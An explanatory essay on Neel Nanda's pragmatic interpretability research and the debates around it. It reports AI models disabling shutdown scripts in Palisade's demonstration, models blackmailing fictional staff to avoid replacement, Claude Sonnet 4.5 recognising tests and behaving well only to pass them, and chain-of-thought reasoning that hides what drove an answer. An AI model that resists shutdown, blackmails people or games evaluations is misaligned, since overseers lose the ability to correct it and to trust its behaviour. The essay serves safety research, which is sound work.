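Nanda's case for reading a model's written reasoning rests on how language models work. A model produces one token at a time, each from a single pass through perhaps 100 layers. That allows about 100 steps in sequence, though Nanda thinks models are inefficient enough that the useful number is more like 5 or 10. When a model writes something down, it can read what it wrote on the next pass and continue, so it can reason for far longer. Similarly, most people can multiply six by five in their heads but would want paper for 7,853 × 8,427.5698, and someone reading over their shoulder could roughly follow the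 working. If a model needs many steps to plan an act of sabotage, some of the plan should appear in the text.

On easy tasks, by contrast, the model doesn't need the text and can write anything. Iván Arcuschin, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, including Nanda, demonstrated this in *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (2025). Nanda told 80,000 Hours that they asked models whether magnesium has a bigger atomic number than aluminium, and then asked the same question with the elements reversed. Models sometimes answered yes both times, which can't be right. Each time, they wrote down facts or arguments in favour of yes and never mentioned the order of the question, although it seemed to be affecting their answers.

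Nanda thinks it is asking too much to expect the chain of thought to faithfully record everything that influenced an answer. The safety concern is whether a model could do something like escape or sabotage code without revealing it in the text. The reversed questions don't show that it could, because comparing two atomic numbers takes almost no reasoning, but they are evidence that a plausible explanation doesn't establish why a model gave its answer. It can also be hard to know when a model needs its chain of thought. A question may look difficult when the model has memorised the answer, or the model may guess and then write nonsense to go with it.

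Researchers can test whether part of the text matters. In *Thought anchors*, Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, whom Nanda was mentoring, studied sentences such as one where a model working on a maths problem writes that its last step may be wrong. Researchers can have the model continue 100 times from just before such a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If it solves the problem more often in the second set, the sentence helped. Like activation patching, this is a controlled experiment, but it changes words instead of activations.

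### How the forecast has held up

In July 2025 Nanda guessed that the chain of thought would remain valuable for another one to three years. He warned that developers might build models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and that more capable models might be able to do harder things without writing anything down. Training could also make the text less informative, especially if developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked good. The AI control researcher who commented on his article was more pessimistic and said that their group generally assumed in its research that chain-of-thought monitoring would not be available.

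Nanda's forecast has held up so far, but its range runs from July 2026 to July 2028, and only the lower end has passed. In June 2026, most leading systems still reasoned in natural language, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). That paper, from Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, also examined a model that partly departs from this pattern.

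DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes along its current draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that people can't read directly. The researchers measured its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret. If people can't interpret those numbers, this depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token after another.

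They then tested whether those numbers could be turned into words. At each position, they kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3 per cent and removed everything else. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final wording at that position or nearby, or were closely related to it. Counting them as readable reduces the opaque depth to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

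In tests, a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's written output as from Gemma 4's. This is reassuring, but the tests had gaps. Most of DiffusionGemma's answers filled many blocks, which it still writes in order. It also never misbehaved on the one available set of tasks designed to reveal misbehaviour, so the researchers couldn't find out whether a monitor would have noticed.

They also found reasoning that disappears from the finished text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, replacing any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then changed it to "Gold". That step is visible only in the intermediate drafts. Engels and colleagues warn that future models with different designs or training could be much harder to read.

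Training pressure is already a practical concern. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the dangers from its models, has a heading about exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot".

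## Is the pragmatic approach the right one?

Nanda likes reading a model's chain of thought partly because it takes no special technique. He had seen simple methods outperform elegant ones, and by July 2025 he had drawn four rules for research from that experience. His team later based a programme on them. Some critics think the programme gives up too much, and at least one thinks the change should have come years earlier.

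### Four rules

Nanda trained as a mathematician and likes elegant, principled ideas, as do many people in his field. He told 80,000 Hours that this taste often misleads them, so his first rule is to keep methods simple. Every extra component takes work to build, can break, and has to be done right before anyone can judge the method. He wants to include a component only if it clearly improves the results.

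He also tells researchers to try the obvious thing first. Anthropic once released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, which listed the bridge as an ingredient in a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs. Nanda loved it, but noticed that few people asked whether a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) could have done the same. He thinks a prompt probably couldn't quite have matched it, but nobody can know without trying. If a simple method solves a problem, he would use it and move on. He thinks researchers who want to invent something should find a problem that simple methods can't solve. He is more lenient with work on new methods, because a technique that eventually proves better may at first perform much worse than ones people have spent years improving.

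His third rule is to test ideas on downstream tasks, which have a measurable result that someone outside interpretability would accept as real. Researchers had often instead measured how closely an explanation approximated the model. For example, they replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and checked how much worse the model performed. Nanda no longer knows how to interpret the result. Keeping 90 per cent of the performance might be enough for one purpose but useless for detecting deception. It is much clearer to ask whether a probe detects harmful prompts better than a language model that reads them. The task does not have to be useful in itself, because its purpose is to separate true claims from false ones.

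The last rule is to distrust results, including one's own. Nanda's example is *A Toy Model of Universality*, a paper of his that two later papers corrected in turn. It studied how neural networks learn group composition, a family of operations that includes modular addition and finding the single shuffle of a pack of cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Although the networks were tiny and every answer was known, evidence that looked good led him to an incomplete explanation.

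Interpretability is especially prone to such mistakes because its researchers claim to know not only that something works but why, and the true reason may be one nobody has considered. Nanda applies the rule to his own opinions too. He hopes to find out within a year or two that some of them are false, because otherwise he is probably deluding himself.

His advice to newcomers follows from the same outlook. He thinks many of them read too much before they try anything. The field is young and has few concepts to learn, so he suggests working through some coding tutorials, replicating a paper that looks exciting, and then asking what it missed or where else its methods might apply. Newcomers need linear algebra but not most advanced mathematics, and a free online notebook has enough computing power to start with. He recommends many tiny projects, since someone who drops a bad idea after two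 weeks has still learned something about choosing ideas.

Interpretability attracts a disproportionate share of newcomers because its puzzles are absorbing and its teaching materials are good. AI control is newer and less crowded, as is work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Nanda thinks someone equally suited to several fields should probably choose a neglected one. But he also thinks people in AI safety overuse this argument, because an excellent researcher in one field may be mediocre in another. He would rather people tried several fields and applied widely.

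### The model that resisted shutdown

Nanda's team applied its own rules when it investigated an alarming demonstration by Palisade Research. In the demonstration, a model worked on ten easy maths problems in a computer terminal. After the third, it received a warning that it would shut down if it went on to the next one. Models had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned for decades that AI systems would learn to preserve themselves. Nanda suspected that this might be a real case of self-preservation, though his manager thought it was boring.

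Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a researcher on the team, began by reading the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model seemed to be trying to do its job. It reasoned that it had been told to solve ten problems and couldn't if it shut down. Sometimes it also reasoned that such an odd situation was probably a puzzle, and that the real task was to get round the script. Nanda compares avoiding shutdown to finish the task to a coding agent snoozing an update on his laptop because it is ten minutes from finishing.

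A chain of thought can be misleading, so the researchers treated this only as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the prompt. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, resistance fell to zero. They also told it not to worry because another model would finish the work. In the most revealing test, they said that once it had finished they would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one, and asked it to let this happen. The model complied, even though a model that wanted to survive would have had far more reason to resist deletion than an interruption to a maths quiz.

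The team stopped there without examining any activations, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing for the fancier techniques. He still thought the work was worth doing. He wants decision makers to believe his team when it finds something truly frightening, so the team must also tell them when a demonstration is less frightening than it looks.

The result explains one model's behaviour in one artificial setting. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that Palisade later found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team couldn't investigate those models because they are closed, but it guessed that models specialised for coding may treat a script they can disable as a puzzle. A confused model could also cause harm if it allows a shutdown only when someone has ranked it above the task, because people rarely rank their instructions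 in advance. Nanda classes this as an accident risk rather than a misalignment risk. He takes both seriously but thinks they need different remedies.

The shutdown result also doesn't explain a separate set of tests, in which Anthropic found that its own and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail staff at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. Rajamanoharan tried two quick variations. When he told a model that it was human, it still used blackmail to survive, and a model that was advising another AI recommended that the other AI preserve itself. Nanda takes this as evidence that the model wasn't simply trying to protect itself. The advice is the better evidence, since the adviser's own survival isn't at stake, whereas a human in the story would also want to survive. But neither variation shows what caused the blackmail, and Nanda doesn't want models that commit it for any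 reason.

### From rules to a programme

On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team turned these habits into a general method. The ultimate aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, to go well. A project should start from a "North Star", a meaningful step towards that aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers can't yet experiment on the future models they care about, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the North Star. They first try the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only if those fail. They use the proxy task to check whether the research is making progress, whereas in applied interpretability the practical task is itself the goal.

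The main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly suppressed this evaluation awareness with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, the method is

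v = a(test) − a(real)
x′ = x − αv

Here a(test) and a(real) are the activations for a prompt that suggests a test and one that suggests real use, and v is the difference between them. During the alignment tests, researchers subtract v, scaled by α, from the model's activations x. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases when researchers reduced its evaluation awareness.

This supports the team's case in two ways. The researchers repaired a safety test that had stopped working, even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete. And SAEs, despite years of effort, did not beat a vector made from two prompts.

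The 8 per cent is not the model's true rate of misalignment, because the steering only partly removed evaluation awareness and Nanda's team considers today's alignment tests highly contrived. The vector might also include part of the model's reluctance to misbehave, in which case subtracting it could produce bad behaviour that would never occur in real use. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it. The experiment does show that Anthropic could not take the original 0 per cent at face value.

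The example also fits the method imperfectly, because Lindsey's team had no proxy task at the start. The researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed people more. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand why. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way.

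Nanda's team does allow for research of this kind, within limits. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could prove the new idea wrong. For example, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version from before it was trained to reason at length. The two models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Once the "Wait" was supplied, the base model could reconsider fairly well by itself, so perhaps it could already backtrack but couldn't identify when to do so. To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

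### Is full understanding still possible?

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows programmers all at once how many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects understanding to stay useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when a new kind of model will break it.

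Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Researchers can disable every part of a model outside their proposed explanation and check whether the model still behaves the same way. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 work explained an existing one. Gao hopes to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use lessons from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

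One commenter replied that the goal is unattainable because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering a single question with certainty would be just as hard, since the researcher would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might change the answer. Self-repair complicates even approximate answers, because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate for it. Still, the commenter liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it was more likely to apply to very different future systems.

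The two sides disagree more about what counts as progress than about which projects should exist. Gao would reward explanations that pass increasingly strict tests of accuracy. Nanda's team would judge ambitious work by what it makes possible on other tasks, because the team learned from working with SAEs that accuracy scores can improve for months without showing whether a method is useful. Gao's evidence doesn't remove that worry, since by Gao's account every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available.

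### Does curiosity need a deadline?

A commenter on the December post whom others call Richard, evidently the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, objected to how the team chooses projects. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to bring benefits within ten years. He thinks asking researchers to justify their impact steers them away from deep discoveries.

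The reply apparently came from Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first. He argued that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps, and that such steps could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could prove beforehand that they would. Ngo then clarified that he had aimed his harshest remarks, about a field that seemed to have given up, mainly at other kinds of safety work. He still considered mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas that seemed robustly good.

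David Bau, whose group ran the Eiffel Tower study, made a similar case at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of the Venetian craftsmen who ground fine glass into spectacles. Galileo used the same glass to make a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary after seeing that it could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no such use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to find out what thinking is, and that people should take it even if the answer has no practical use.

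A reader pointed out that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day and wasn't just idly stargazing. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revision brings the story closer to the December post, which also argues that curiosity should have a purpose. But Galileo's example can't show how many researchers should work this way, because people forget those whose curiosity led to nothing.

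Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team is advising the next researcher to join the field, and it argues that undirected research probably already has more than its share of people because many scientists prefer to follow their curiosity. This is plausible, but the team admits that it can't easily tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is. The team also assumes that the reader's main aim is to make AGI go well. Bau has a different aim, so he can reject the advice without disputing any of the evidence.

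### When the score improves and understanding doesn't

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the compromise between understanding models and improving scores combines the worst of both. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but have to compete with methods that skip it. Projects survive if they beat the simple baselines, whether or not they taught anyone anything. Yogesh wants researchers to commit to one of the two goals.

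The critique's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. These descriptions are easier to read than unlabelled latents. But Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model could add things that aren't there. For example, it could describe a model as thinking about being tested when the activation contains no such thought. Yogesh concludes that the technique doesn't explain the mechanism and may not be safe to rely on for monitoring either.

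That is a good reason not to treat one description as proof, but it doesn't make the technique useless. Researchers could plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether the descriptions help people find it, or use a description to predict how the model will behave after a given change. Nanda's team recommends both kinds of test, which measure understanding as well as performance. So the choice between understanding and scores is less stark than Yogesh suggests, provided researchers pick the right task.

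Choosing the proxy task is the hard part. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the December post, objects that the post never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The post does warn of this danger. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and miss every strategic lie. The post recommends that researchers keep looking for such failures themselves, but that depends on their being able to imagine them. One commenter gave the example of starting a model's reply with the opening words of a confession. This can make today's models reveal secrets, but smarter models may learn to expect the trick, so success now may be weak evidence that the method will keep working.

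### Was the failure foreseeable?

Another commenter on the post thanked Nanda for changing course openly, then said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The commenter is apparently Dan Hendrycks, since he mentions leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda on which Hendrycks was lead author. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah for letting one approach dominate for so long.

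Nanda partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that interpretability gets more attention than its results justify, partly because striking demonstrations spread on social media without their caveats. But he thinks researchers were right to test how far the ambitious approach could go. Hendrycks's early scepticism now looks justified, though a long shot may have been worth trying even if it fails, and this one produced some useful tools.

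A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the broader charge that the field has produced no major innovations. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting image models to find one that beat the existing best. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns it has already seen, led to better designs for another type of language model. These examples show that studying internals can produce useful results, but they are weaker evidence on safety, which was Hendrycks's concern, because they mostly made models more capable.

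### What happened in 2026

In the interview, Nanda imagined the ambitious researchers having "some epic new research results" within a year and making him look wrong. He meant this as an illustration of how mistaken he might be, not a forecast. The year has passed, and no result has clearly proved him wrong. Nick Cammarata made the strongest challenge in October, when he argued that most neurons are understandable after all, but Nanda disputes this. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward Nanda's position. Its natural language autoencoders describe activations without showing how the model computes with them, so they don't vindicate reverse engineering. Nanda's own team has largely worked as it said it would, and its studies of Gemini probes and DiffusionGemma both relied on measurable tasks.

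The field has not settled on one approach. In their November survey, Barez and colleagues describe six orientations with different goals, assumptions and trade-offs, including pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The other four involve studying how models learn, tracing the causes of their behaviour over time, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. The survey's open problems include one for the pragmatic side, whether proxy tasks faithfully represent what researchers care about, and one for the ambitious side, when anyone needs a mechanistic understanding of a model at all.
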